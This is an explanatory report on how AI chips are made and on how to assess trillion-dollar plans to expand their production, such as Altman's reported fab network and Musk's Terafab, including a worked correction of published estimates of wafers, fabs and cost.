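# Trillion-dollar plans to expand AI chip production: how to judge whether they are feasible and what they would do to AI timelines

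## How AI chips are made and how their output is counted

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models such as ChatGPT. Since 2024 several business leaders have proposed to expand the manufacture of these chips on a scale that would cost trillions of dollars. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion, and Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to make a terawatt of AI chips a year. To judge whether such a plan could work, and whether it would bring advanced AI sooner, one needs to know roughly how a chip comes into being, which companies hold each stage of the work, and what the industry's units mean. (The "terawatt a year" in particular is easy to get wrong.)

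### From blank wafer to data centre

A chip factory, or fab, works on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Each wafer goes through a repeated cycle of steps, described in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another adds photoresist, a coating that changes chemically where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects light through a mask, which acts as a stencil for one layer of the design, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Developing and etching, with gases or chemical baths, turn that pattern into open channels. On some layers the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how well particular spots conduct, and this creates the transistors, the switches that do the computing. The early rounds of the cycle build the transistors, and the later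 ones build the metal wiring between them (imec, *How are microchips made?*).

The industry labels its manufacturing processes 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm and so on, with smaller numbers for newer processes, and calls processors made with the newest ones advanced logic. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 layers of lithography. About 20 of those layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns.

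When the last layer is done, the fab tests every chip on the wafer with fine probes and records which ones work. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies, and the fab scraps the ones that failed.

To become an AI chip, a good die must be packaged with memory that can supply data as fast as the die can calculate. A packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce in their own fabs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic, calls its version of this advanced packaging CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how dies and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. The keynote *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* includes a film of this step for Blackwell, Nvidia's processor generation of that year.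 One interposer wafer takes 32 dies and 128 memory stacks. Each Blackwell processor joins two dies, so a wafer makes 16 processors with eight stacks each. The next generation, Vera Rubin, has since gone into full production, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*.

The testing firm KYEC then runs each processor for several hours in an oven at 125 °C. Robots at Foxconn place more than 10,000 components on the circuit board. Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Dell and others assemble 72 processors into a rack that weighs 1.8 tonnes and contains two miles of copper cable. The rack goes to a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and connections to other racks.

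### How long it takes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the fabrication of the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and the packaging about 8 weeks before. However, Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks for logic, and its *Methodology* gives 10, with a range of 8 to 14. The 10 weeks start when the fab finishes the wafer, so they leave out the months the wafer spent in the fab and understate the total production time.

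A wafer spends an average of 12 weeks in the fab, according to a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association article quoted by EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site. Advanced processes take 14 to 20 weeks. The same site's rule of thumb, one to two days per mask layer, gives a similar range of 70 to 140 days, or 10 to 20 weeks, for 70 layers. The wafer spends most of this time waiting in queues, because very expensive machines can only be kept fully used if there is always work ready for them. A fab could shorten the queues by starting fewer wafers, but it would then make fewer chips.

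Adding the 10 weeks to the 14 to 20 gives 24 to 30 weeks, about half a year. If a programme committed $1 trillion to chip plants on 1 January 2027 and already had a finished fab ready to start wafers that day, its first AI processors would ship between the middle of June and the end of July. A real programme must build the fab first, which Patel estimates takes two to three years. Making the chips is therefore the short part of the lead time (the time from committing money to receiving usable output). It still affects counts by calendar year, because most wafers that a fab starts in the second half of a year become chips in the next one.

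### Who controls each stage

The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines, and no other company has a competitive machine. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but doubts that it will be able to make many.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make logic chips at 5 nm and below, with a low case of 85% and a high case of 95%. Epoch AI also describes CoWoS packaging capacity as essentially TSMC's. That may be slightly too strong, because Nvidia names two other packaging firms, SPIL and Amkor, at the same step in its film.

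SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by SamMobile (2026), which leaves at most 17% for Micron. Three quarters earlier, Counterpoint put their shares at 57%, 22% and 21%, as Lapedus reported in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and a fourth company is growing in DRAM. Counterpoint's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives the Chinese maker CXMT 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year before. Memory makers can therefore gain market share on one another within a year, which has not happened so far in EUV lithography.

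Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 77% of what the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate omits Huawei, Microsoft, Meta and several others, so Nvidia's share of worldwide spending must be somewhat lower. The four largest US designers already use most of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about a tenth of its advanced logic wafers.

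So a new entrant that wants to make AI chips without TSMC still needs ASML's machines, and it needs memory from one of three suppliers unless it learns to make memory itself.

### Wafers, yield and FLOP

Chipmakers measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. TSMC classifies a fab that handles about 25,000 wafers a month as "mega" and one that handles more than 100,000 as "giga". At 3 nm, TSMC started nearly 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources in the Taiwanese press.

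World totals need more care because sources may count different processes. The industry association SEMI put advanced capacity at 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 and forecast 1.16 million for 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025 come to only about 360,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 5 nm. Idle capacity could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it, so SEMI's "advanced" category presumably includes older processes too. A proposal equal to a tenth of SEMI's 2025 total would be more than a quarter of Epoch AI's.

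Wafer starts also leave out yield, the share of chips made that work. Epoch AI gives the conversion, which in words is:

wafers needed = processors ÷ (processors per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yields in advanced processes are typically between 50% and 85%, and they are lower for larger dies. Packaging yields are higher, at 95% to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS, but a packaging failure also scraps the good dies and the memory attached to them. If a wafer has room for 60 dies (a round number for illustration) and each processor needs two, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95% give about 20 working processors per wafer, so a million processors need about 50,000 wafers. That number rises to about 70,000 at a die yield of 50% and falls to about 41,000 at 85%. A new fab with low yields can therefore meet its wafer target and still fall far short of its chip target.

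Analysts measure computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and training compute, the total number of operations used to train one AI model, is measured in FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip on which much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024 ran, does about 10^15 FLOP per second. Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. If 100,000 H100-equivalents ran at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform 10^15 × 10^5 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs reach only part of full speed.

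FLOP per second is a rough measure for comparing chips. Newer chips get some of their speed from using less precise numbers, so the ratio between two chips depends on the number format used for the comparison. A FLOP count also leaves out how fast data travel between chips, which matters because large models run on many chips at once. Patel puts the gap between the H100's generation and Blackwell at two or three times in FLOP per second, but at around twenty times when both serve certain large models to users quickly.

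### What "a terawatt a year" means

The largest proposals count chips by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt of AI chips is enough to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt, and a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts. TechPowerUp (2025) gives 128 kilovolt-amperes for a rack of 72 Blackwell processors, which is close to 128 kilowatts. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 7,800 racks, or 560,000 processors, though the real number would be somewhat lower because cooling uses part of the power. Converting a target in gigawatts into FLOP also requires an assumption about efficiency, because each generation of chips tends to do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of 2030's chips should compute more than a gigawatt of today's.

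Chip production of one terawatt per year means that the chips made in one year would together draw one terawatt when running. People often misapply the unit to consumption, writing that a project's chips would "consume one terawatt per year". A watt is already a rate, one joule of energy per second, so the power that chips draw is measured in watts, without "per year".

The difference matters because each year's chips add to those already in service. If factories keep making one terawatt of chips a year and each chip serves for five years (the period Patel uses to calculate an H100's hourly cost), the chips in service will draw five terawatts by the end of the fifth year. Running around the clock, one year's batch uses 8,760 terawatt-hours of energy a year.

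The same mistake is easy to make with smaller numbers. OpenAI had roughly two gigawatts at the end of 2025, by Patel's figures, and Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Those 52 gigawatts should be compared with the about 1.4 gigawatts OpenAI added during 2025, not with the two it had in total.

### Why computing power matters to AI

AI companies use computing power to train models, run experiments and serve users. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which is the main reason to expect that more chips would speed up progress. Researchers also test ideas in smaller runs before using them in a large one, and a shortage of chips limits how many ideas they can test. Serving users brings in revenue that funds training and experiments, but it also competes with them for chips. Patel estimated in March 2026 that if Anthropic, the maker of the Claude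 models, added $60 billion of yearly revenue, it would need about four more gigawatts to serve the new customers, even if its computing power for research and training did not grow. Doubling the supply of chips would therefore not necessarily double the size of training runs.

### The questions to answer, in order

Each answer supplies something that the next question needs, whether the plan is Terafab or the $1 trillion programme of January 2027.

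1. What exactly does the plan propose, and how much of it already exists?
2. How many wafers, fabs and dollars does its target require?
3. Which input is the scarcest, in the sense that it limits total output whatever anyone spends on the others?
4. When would new fabs deliver, given the time for construction, process development and hiring?
5. Are there enough electricity, water and materials?
6. Would investors and customers commit the money?
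7. How much computing power does the plan add, year by year, beyond the baseline (the growth to expect without it)?
8. How much sooner would AI reach a given level of capability?
9. Once AI can itself do AI research, how much faster would it advance with the extra chips?

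## Establish what is proposed: the sums, the targets and what has been built

Between March and November 2026, company statements, filings and news reports gave at least five different costs for the Terafab project: $20 billion to $25 billion, $55 billion, $119 billion, $16.8 billion and $100 billion. The figures differ partly because one describes a joint venture at its launch, another comes from a tax application, and another covers only the first phase of construction. Sam Altman's $5 trillion to $7 trillion is a different kind of figure because no company ever announced it.

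So the first job with any plan is to sort its figures into four kinds:

- A sum sought is what someone is said to want to raise. It binds nobody, and it often comes from unnamed people.
- An inferred cost is what an analyst works out from a target, for example by converting a terawatt of chips a year into factories. The people behind the plan may never have mentioned it.
- An announced sum is one that a company has published or filed with an authority. It often covers several phases, and the later ones may never happen.
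- Money spent appears in company accounts, usually mixed with the company's other projects.

An announced sum is more believable when signed contracts back it, such as orders for machines, sales to customers or government grant agreements, because withdrawing then costs money. A target like "one terawatt a year" is a goal for output, not a statement of what the announced money will buy.

### Altman's $5 trillion to $7 trillion

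In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that Altman was trying to raise money for a network of chip fabs. He had talked with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, about $8 billion to $10 billion in G42's case. Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported a plan hundreds of times that size. According to the article's opening, reproduced by OODA Loop (2024), several people familiar with the matter put the cost at "several trillion dollars", but only one of them said the project could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks $7 trillion for new AI chips* noted that neither OpenAI nor Altman confirmed the report.

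Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* sets out the roles that the Journal described. Investors would supply the money, perhaps partly as loans. Existing contract chipmakers such as TSMC would run the fabs, other companies would run the power plants, and OpenAI would commit to being a large customer. Altman had met Sheikh Tahnoun of the United Arab Emirates and Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, but the talks were preliminary. The US government was wary of giving foreign governments influence over chip supply. Maginative's *Sam Altman Is Raising Trillions to Boost the World’s Chip-Building Capacity* adds that the money would pay for potentially dozens of fabs over the next few years.

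The sum was far out of proportion to the industry. Fortune (2024) pointed out that it exceeded the market value of any company, including Microsoft at $3.1 trillion. Worldwide chip sales were $527 billion in 2023, so $7 trillion was about 13 years of sales. Tom's Hardware also gives the industry's expected spending on fab equipment in 2024 as $97 billion, a rate at which $5 trillion to $7 trillion would have paid for 52 to 72 years of equipment.

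Investors and researchers soon objected to the plan. Fortune (2024) quoted Sam Lessin, a Silicon Valley investor and former Facebook executive, who called it "showmanship", and Sasha Luccioni of the AI platform Hugging Face, who warned about the natural resources it would require. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also doubted that so much was needed, saying that month that faster chips would keep the world's needs well below such a sum. In June 2024 C. C. Wei, the head of TSMC, said Altman was too aggressive for him to believe.

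In September 2024 the New York Times described Altman's meeting with TSMC executives. According to people briefed on it, he told them that building 36 chip plants and additional data centres would take $7 trillion and many years. The executives thought this so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro".

Tom's Hardware put the cost of a leading-edge fab at $20 billion to $30 billion in 2024, so the plan's 36 fabs would have cost about $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion. That leaves around $6 trillion for data centres, power plants and whatever else the plan included, although Altman may have had much bigger fabs in mind, which would change the split. Most of the $7 trillion was therefore probably never meant for chip production, and it is a poor benchmark for a programme that only builds fabs.

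Altman's own remarks fit this reading. Just before the Journal's article appeared, he wrote on X that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centres than people were planning to build. Afterwards he joked on X that he might as well make it $8 trillion. In March 2024 he told Lex Fridman on his podcast that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, and he called the figure misinformation. His denial and the New York Times account could both be true if he told TSMC what the whole build-out would cost many investors over many years, but wasn't trying to raise that sum himself. In that case, nearly everyone has repeated an inferred cost as the amount he was seeking.

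The plan produced no fabs. By September 2024, according to the New York Times, OpenAI had reduced its ambitions to hundreds of billions of dollars. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a four-year, $500 billion programme to build data centres in America with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. In September 2025 Altman published his aim of a gigawatt a week. The next month Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI with memory and spoke of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, but such letters don't usually oblige anyone to buy or build anything. OpenAI had thus gone from proposing fabs to proposing data centres full of other companies' chips. Reaching a gigawatt a week would still require fabs, which OpenAI's plan leaves others to pay for.

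### Terafab up to December 2026

Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 at a disused power station in Austin, Texas. Teslarati, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, described it as a joint venture between Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, Musk's AI company, that would cost $20 billion to $25 billion and aim to produce one terawatt of AI computing a year. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) describes the original plan for two facilities in Austin, each making a single chip design. One design was for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots, and the other was for SpaceX's planned data centres in space.

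The $20 billion to $25 billion cost is far too small for the target of a terawatt a year that appeared alongside it. By the 2024 estimate, that sum pays for about one leading-edge fab, and the factories needed to meet the target would cost trillions.

In May the project got a new site and a higher price. SpaceX planned to spend $55 billion initially on a plant at the Gibbons Creek Reservoir in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, and as much as $119 billion if it built further phases, according to a public notice about its application for a property tax abatement, which Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported. A company applying for such a tax break has good reason to list every phase it might build, so $119 billion is better read as a ceiling than as a budget. The county granted a full abatement in return for $10 million at once and $20 million a year for 35 years, or $710 million in all, according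 to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

The firmest figure comes from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), which on 6 August put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, with a state grant of $30 million. That is less than a third of the $55 billion and about a seventh of the $119 billion. The release describes a plant of 100 million square feet that would make logic and memory and package them under one roof. It has no figure for wafers or chips, so the first phase's contribution to the terawatt is unknown. According to Pressecop24's *TEXAS*, an article on a small German news site, SpaceX has since called Terafab a "$100 billion project" on its own website and written that later phases could raise the investment considerably.

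The terawatt was an output target at the launch. In August, SpaceX and Tesla instead said that their combined demand for chips would exceed one terawatt a year, and they gave no date for reaching that level, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* observed. Companies can forecast demand without promising to supply it. International Business Times Australia's *Musk's Tesla, SpaceX Confirm $16.8 Billion 'Terafab' Chip Plant* still repeats a report that the completed plant would produce more than a terawatt a year, and mentions a goal of making up to 50 times as many AI chips as the major suppliers now make annually. If both goals describe the same output and the chips draw about as much power as today's, current world production of AI chips would be about 20 gigawatts a year.

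#### Who would run it

Intel announced in April 2026 that it was joining Terafab, in a post on X that repeated the aim of a terawatt a year. Tom's Hardware expects the first phase to use 14A, Intel's next manufacturing process. The terms are still unknown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, most observers assume that Intel will license the process to Terafab, but it is unclear whether Intel will also help it reach volume production.

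In early October Musk confirmed that TSMC was in talks as well. When rumours spread that TSMC would build and operate the plant, he replied, "No, we will build and run the fab." He added that TSMC could sublease part of it, but nothing more. Tom's Hardware doubts that TSMC would want to, because it has about ten new fab phases planned and a plant fitted out for Intel's process would need different equipment and materials for TSMC's. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said at around the same time that Intel was staying in the project.

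Terafab is more ambitious than Altman's plan in who would run the fabs. Altman would have left that to companies that already ran fabs, while neither Tesla nor SpaceX has ever operated a fab for advanced logic.

#### What has been built

SpaceX began with a smaller research fab, breaking ground in April 2026 at Tesla's factory site in Austin, according to Reuters reporting that Jalopnik cites.

Evidence from Grimes County is mixed. Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counted the first phase as the largest project started in October 2026, as reported by Obando (2026) in *$17B Tesla manufacturing plant led October’s construction starts rebound*. It was more than three times the size of the next largest nonresidential project, a $4.9 billion group of Amazon data centres, according to Xataka's *Elon Musk acaba de empezar a construir el edificio más grande*. But Dodge counts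 a project's whole value in the month it starts. Its $16.8 billion figure is the amount announced in August, and the builders had spent far less than that by the end of October.

Pressecop24 cites a local television report of 24 November that described cleared land, wider access roads and heavy construction traffic. In December, another local station, KXXV, reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that the construction window did not open until 1 December and would run to the end of 2028. The county was still reviewing permits, which officials called a critical step toward breaking ground, and SpaceX had just applied for a concrete-mixing plant. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), identified new buildings in photographs of the site published in late November,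 though these might be temporary or auxiliary structures. The companies seem to have prepared the site during the autumn but probably had not begun the fab itself by early December.

The schedule is tight. iXBT gives May or June 2027 for a first working test chip from the research fab in Austin and the third quarter of 2028 for volume production in Grimes County. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX also promised chips in volume in 2028 on its 20 October earnings call. The third quarter of 2028 is 19 to 22 months after the construction window opened and before it closes, which is faster than the two to three years Dylan Patel allows for building a fab.

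#### What has been spent

Reports of Tesla's and SpaceX's results do not show how much of their spending has gone to Terafab. Tesla's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Trades Flat After Hours Following Drop In Q3 Revenue* (2026). SpaceX's was $19.6 billion in the same quarter, and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* attributes the sharp rise largely to computing infrastructure. SpaceX presumably bought most of the chips for that infrastructure from other companies, so its total is a poor guide to spending on Terafab.

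Tesla also lowered its forecast of capital spending for 2026 from over $25 billion to over $20 billion (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*). The forecast covers cars, robots and data centres as well, so the cut does not prove that Terafab has been delayed. It does show how easily a company can revise a sum it has announced but not yet committed.

### Other plans near this scale

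SoftBank has the closest thing to another trillion-dollar plan. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that Son wanted to build an industrial complex for AI and robotics in Arizona that might cost up to $1 trillion, and that he hoped TSMC would play a prominent part. Bloomberg described talks with officials and companies but did not report any signed contracts, so the $1 trillion is money Son was still seeking.

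The established chipmakers have announced smaller sums and built more. TSMC raised its announced investment in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025. A grant agreement signed in November 2024 covers more than $65 billion of that, for three fabs, the first of which is already making chips. The US government agreed to pay TSMC up to $6.6 billion as the company reaches agreed milestones. The agreement does not force TSMC to build, but the company would forfeit grant money if it stopped early.

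Micron announced $200 billion of American investment in June 2025, a quarter of it for research, and its grant agreement is worth up to about $6.2 billion. Samsung signed a grant agreement for up to about $4.7 billion towards more than $37 billion of investment in Texas. It also has a $16.5 billion contract to make chips there for Tesla until 2033. Tesla signed that contract in July 2025, eight months before Musk launched Terafab. A customer contract like this is probably the best evidence that a fab will run, because it covers the sale of the chips as well as the building.

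South Korean companies have announced the largest figures. In November 2025 Samsung announced 450 trillion won (about $310 billion) of domestic investment over five years, across the whole group and not just in chips. In the same month Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, said that SK Hynix's cluster of fabs at Yongin might cost about 600 trillion won (about $410 billion). That estimate is five times the 120 trillion won SK Hynix had planned to spend when it first chose the site. SK Hynix can decide on each fab separately, and it began building the first in February 2025.

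Much of this construction would go ahead without a trillion-dollar programme, so it belongs mostly in the baseline. An analyst who adds a new programme to that baseline needs to avoid counting the same fabs twice.

### The figures side by side

The $1 trillion example programme of January 2027 is much firmer than any real plan of its size. By assumption, its money is under contract from the first day, although none has yet reached a builder or a machine maker. The programme is about 60 times as large as Terafab's first phase and six times TSMC's announced investment in Arizona, and is close to what the 36 fabs in Altman's plan would have cost at 2024 prices.

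In the table, a dash means that a figure does not apply or is not public.

| Plan | Sought | Inferred | Announced or filed | Spent by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's fab network (2024) | $5–7 trillion, from one unnamed person | $0.7–1.1 trillion for 36 fabs alone | None | No fabs built |
| Terafab | – | Trillions of dollars for one terawatt a year | $20–25 billion at launch; $55 billion filed, up to $119 billion with further phases; $16.8 billion for the first phase | Not separately reported; research fab begun, main site in preparation |
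| SoftBank's Arizona complex | Up to $1 trillion | – | None | – |
| TSMC in Arizona | – | – | $165 billion, with a grant agreement covering more than $65 billion | Part; first fab in production |
| Micron in the US | – | – | $200 billion, including $50 billion for research | Part |
| Samsung | – | – | More than $37 billion in Texas; about $310 billion in South Korea across the group | Part |
| SK Hynix at Yongin | – | About $410 billion, by its parent group's chairman | 120 trillion won in the original plan | Part; first fab begun in 2025 |
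| Example programme | – | – | $1 trillion, fully committed | Nothing on 1 January 2027 |

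## Convert a computing target into wafers, factories and cost

Converting a target such as a terawatt of chips a year into a cost takes four steps. Published estimates have been wrong at several of these steps, in one case by a factor of twelve.

1. Divide the target by the power that one rack draws, then multiply by the number of processors in a rack. This gives the number of processors.
2. Work out how many chips of each kind those processors need, and divide by the number of working chips a wafer gives. Logic and memory need separate counts. Yield belongs in this step and no other.
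3. Divide the wafers per year by 12, then by the monthly capacity of a fab of the right kind. If the fabs will stand idle part of the time, allow for it here.
4. Multiply the number of fabs of each kind by what that kind costs.

### One gigawatt, then a terawatt

In *Terafab: One Terawatt of Compute Per Year* (2026), a former ASML engineer estimates how many logic wafers are needed for a gigawatt of AI chips. At about 120 kilowatts per Blackwell rack, a gigawatt powers 600,000 processors. A wafer fits 69 Blackwell dies. At a yield of 70%, 48 of them work, which is enough for 24 processors with two dies each, so 600,000 processors need about 25,000 wafers. The racks also contain central processors (CPUs) and networking chips, so the engineer widens the estimate to 25,000 to 30,000 wafers.

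Patel gives higher figures for Rubin, and he includes memory. The table scales his numbers for one gigawatt up to a terawatt a year.

| Kind of wafer | One gigawatt | One terawatt a year | The same, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic at 3 nm | 55,000 | 55 million | 4.6 million |
| Logic at 5 nm | 6,000 | 6 million | 0.5 million |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | 170 million | 14.2 million |
| Total | 231,000 | 231 million | 19.3 million |

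Patel did not mention yield, but he was counting the wafers that fabs have to process, so his numbers presumably already allow for the chips that fail.

Nearly three quarters of the wafers are memory. That is easy to forget, because most discussion of AI chips concerns the processors.

The total exceeds the world's capacity for all kinds of chips, which is about 16 million wafers a month according to Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026). Only about 5 million of those are memory or logic at 4 nm and below.

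The same ratios work in the other direction, from a fab plan to gigawatts. In November 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Terafab had told equipment suppliers it wanted to reach about a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 of them memory and 300,000 logic, as *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026) relates. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* puts it slightly later. At Patel's ratios, 700,000 memory wafers a month are enough for 49 gigawatts a year and 300,000 logic wafers for 59. The plant could therefore complete about 49 gigawatts of chips a year, and the spare logic would have no memory to go with it unless Terafab bought some elsewhere. So the most specific plan that has come out of Terafab amounts to about 5% of its terawatt. (Some of the chips are for robots and cars,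 which need less memory, so the real balance may differ.)

### Bernstein's estimate, and a month mistaken for a year

The best-known cost of a terawatt a year comes from Bernstein, an investment research firm. A team led by its analyst Stacy Rasgon published a note within days of Terafab's launch in March 2026. Wallstreetcn gives the fullest account of it, and iTiger's *Musk's 'Trillion-Wafer Fab' Vision Highlights AI Chip Supply Crunch* repeats the main figures:

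- 7 million to 18 million wafer starts a month
- 140 to 360 new fabs, each handling 50,000 wafers a month
- $35 billion per fab, which makes $5 trillion to $13 trillion in all

These numbers are consistent. Seven million wafers a month divided by 50,000 per fab is 140 fabs, which cost $4.9 trillion at $35 billion each. At the upper end, 360 fabs cost $12.6 trillion. Patel's ratios give 19.3 million wafers a month, just above the top of Bernstein's range. Bernstein called its calculation very rough and left out networking, optical, analog and power chips.

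The wafer counts behind the estimate don't match its number of fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* attributes three annual figures to Bernstein: 22.4 million wafers for Rubin Ultra processors, 2.716 million for Vera CPUs and 15.824 million for memory. They add up to 40.9 million wafers a year, or 3.4 million a month. About 68 fabs, each producing 50,000 wafers a month, would be enough, but the same article reports that Bernstein estimated 142 to 358.

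The figures fit if the memory count is per month. The two logic counts total 25.116 million wafers a year, or 2.093 million a month. Adding 15.824 million memory wafers gives 17.917 million a month. At 50,000 wafers a month per fab, that requires 358 fabs, which matches the upper figure that Tom's Hardware reports. Wallstreetcn describes memory as the dominant part of the demand, which also supports the monthly reading, since an annual count would make memory the smaller part. The monthly reading gives 190,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, close to Patel's 170,000, while the annual one gives under 16,000.

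The logic wafer counts can't be monthly too, because that would imply far too few working dies per wafer. A Rubin Ultra rack holds 576 dies and, by the former ASML engineer's figures, should draw 600 kilowatts, so a terawatt needs 960 million dies. At 22.4 million wafers a year, each wafer would have to yield 43 working dies, or 62% of the 69 that fit, which is a normal yield. At 22.4 million wafers a month, each would yield fewer than four.

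Somebody between Bernstein and the published article very probably mistook a monthly memory figure for an annual one, which made the figure twelve times too small. This doesn't affect the headline estimate of $5 trillion to $13 trillion, but any calculation that starts from the published wafer counts will be wrong.

### The Tom's Hardware recount

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* criticizes Bernstein mainly for using one size and price for both logic and memory fabs, and the criticism is sound. A capacity of 50,000 wafers a month is too high for a typical leading-edge logic fab and too low for a memory fab. The article instead estimates 20,000 wafers a month and about $30 billion for a logic fab, and 150,000 wafers a month and at least $20 billion for a memory fab.

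From these, it calculated that 105 logic fabs would be needed, or 126 after allowing for an 80% yield, and 9 memory fabs, or 12 after allowing for a 70% yield. The 126 logic fabs would cost $3.78 trillion and the 12 memory fabs $240 billion. Adding packaging plants brought the total to "well north of $4 trillion".

This recount contains three mistakes, and they don't all shift the result in the same direction. The largest is the memory count, which was carried over from the wrong unit. Producing 15.824 million wafers a month requires about 105 memory fabs that each make 150,000, or about 150 fabs if one applies the 70% yield. The second mistake is applying yield at all at this stage. Tom's Hardware itself notes that Bernstein had used fixed yield assumptions to convert chips to wafers, so the recount counts the same failed chips twice. The third, a small one, is in the arithmetic for an 80%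 yield. The article should have divided 105 by 0.8, which gives 131, but it seems to have added 20% instead, which gives 126.

The corrected recount comes to about 105 logic fabs costing $3.1 trillion and 105 memory fabs costing $2.1 trillion, or $5.2 trillion before packaging. The total rises by only about 30%, because the second yield allowance had offset part of the missing memory cost, but memory's share of the total rises from 6% to 40%. A plan based on the original recount would have built 12 memory fabs for 126 logic fabs, leaving most of its processors without memory.

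For comparison, TSMC has built about 50 fab modules for 300 mm wafers over two decades, and the three big memory makers together have about 30, according to Tom's Hardware. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports that SEMI counted nearly 89 fabs in planning or construction worldwide for 2026 to 2030.

Fabs vary too much in size for their number to be a reliable basis for comparison, though. Among new American logic plants alone, the first phase of TSMC's Arizona site handles 20,000 wafers a month and Intel's Fab 52 handles 40,000, according to Tom's Hardware. A safer comparison is the cost of adding enough capacity to start one more wafer each month. Bernstein's assumptions put that cost at $700,000 for both logic and memory, while the Tom's Hardware assumptions put it at $1.5 million for logic and about $133,000 for memory. Bernstein's figure is therefore less than half the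 Tom's Hardware figure for logic and about five times the figure for memory.

The Swiss bank UBS offers a third set of costs in a July 2026 report on Terafab, described in Zhao Ying's (赵颖) *未来5年砸出今年全年市场规模？*. UBS inferred what the $55 billion in SpaceX's tax filing might build: memory capacity of about 80,000 wafers a month, two logic fabs of about 20,000 each, and packaging, testing and mask-making facilities. At the Tom's Hardware prices, the wafer capacity alone would cost $71 billion, so UBS must expect Terafab to build more cheaply. But UBS worked backward from a budget, and nobody has yet built a plant like this at that price.

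### What $1 trillion would buy

If the example programme pays Bernstein's price for its fabs, it can buy 28.6 fabs that each process 50,000 wafers a month. Together they would process 1.43 million wafers a month, or 17.1 million a year. At Patel's 231,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 74 gigawatts of chips a year.

One gigawatt a year takes 61,000 logic wafers, about a quarter of a logic fab's output, and 170,000 memory wafers, just under a tenth of a memory fab's output. At the Tom's Hardware prices, that capacity costs $7.6 billion for logic and $1.9 billion for memory. At the combined $9.5 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 27 logic fabs and 10 memory fabs, enough for about 105 gigawatts a year.

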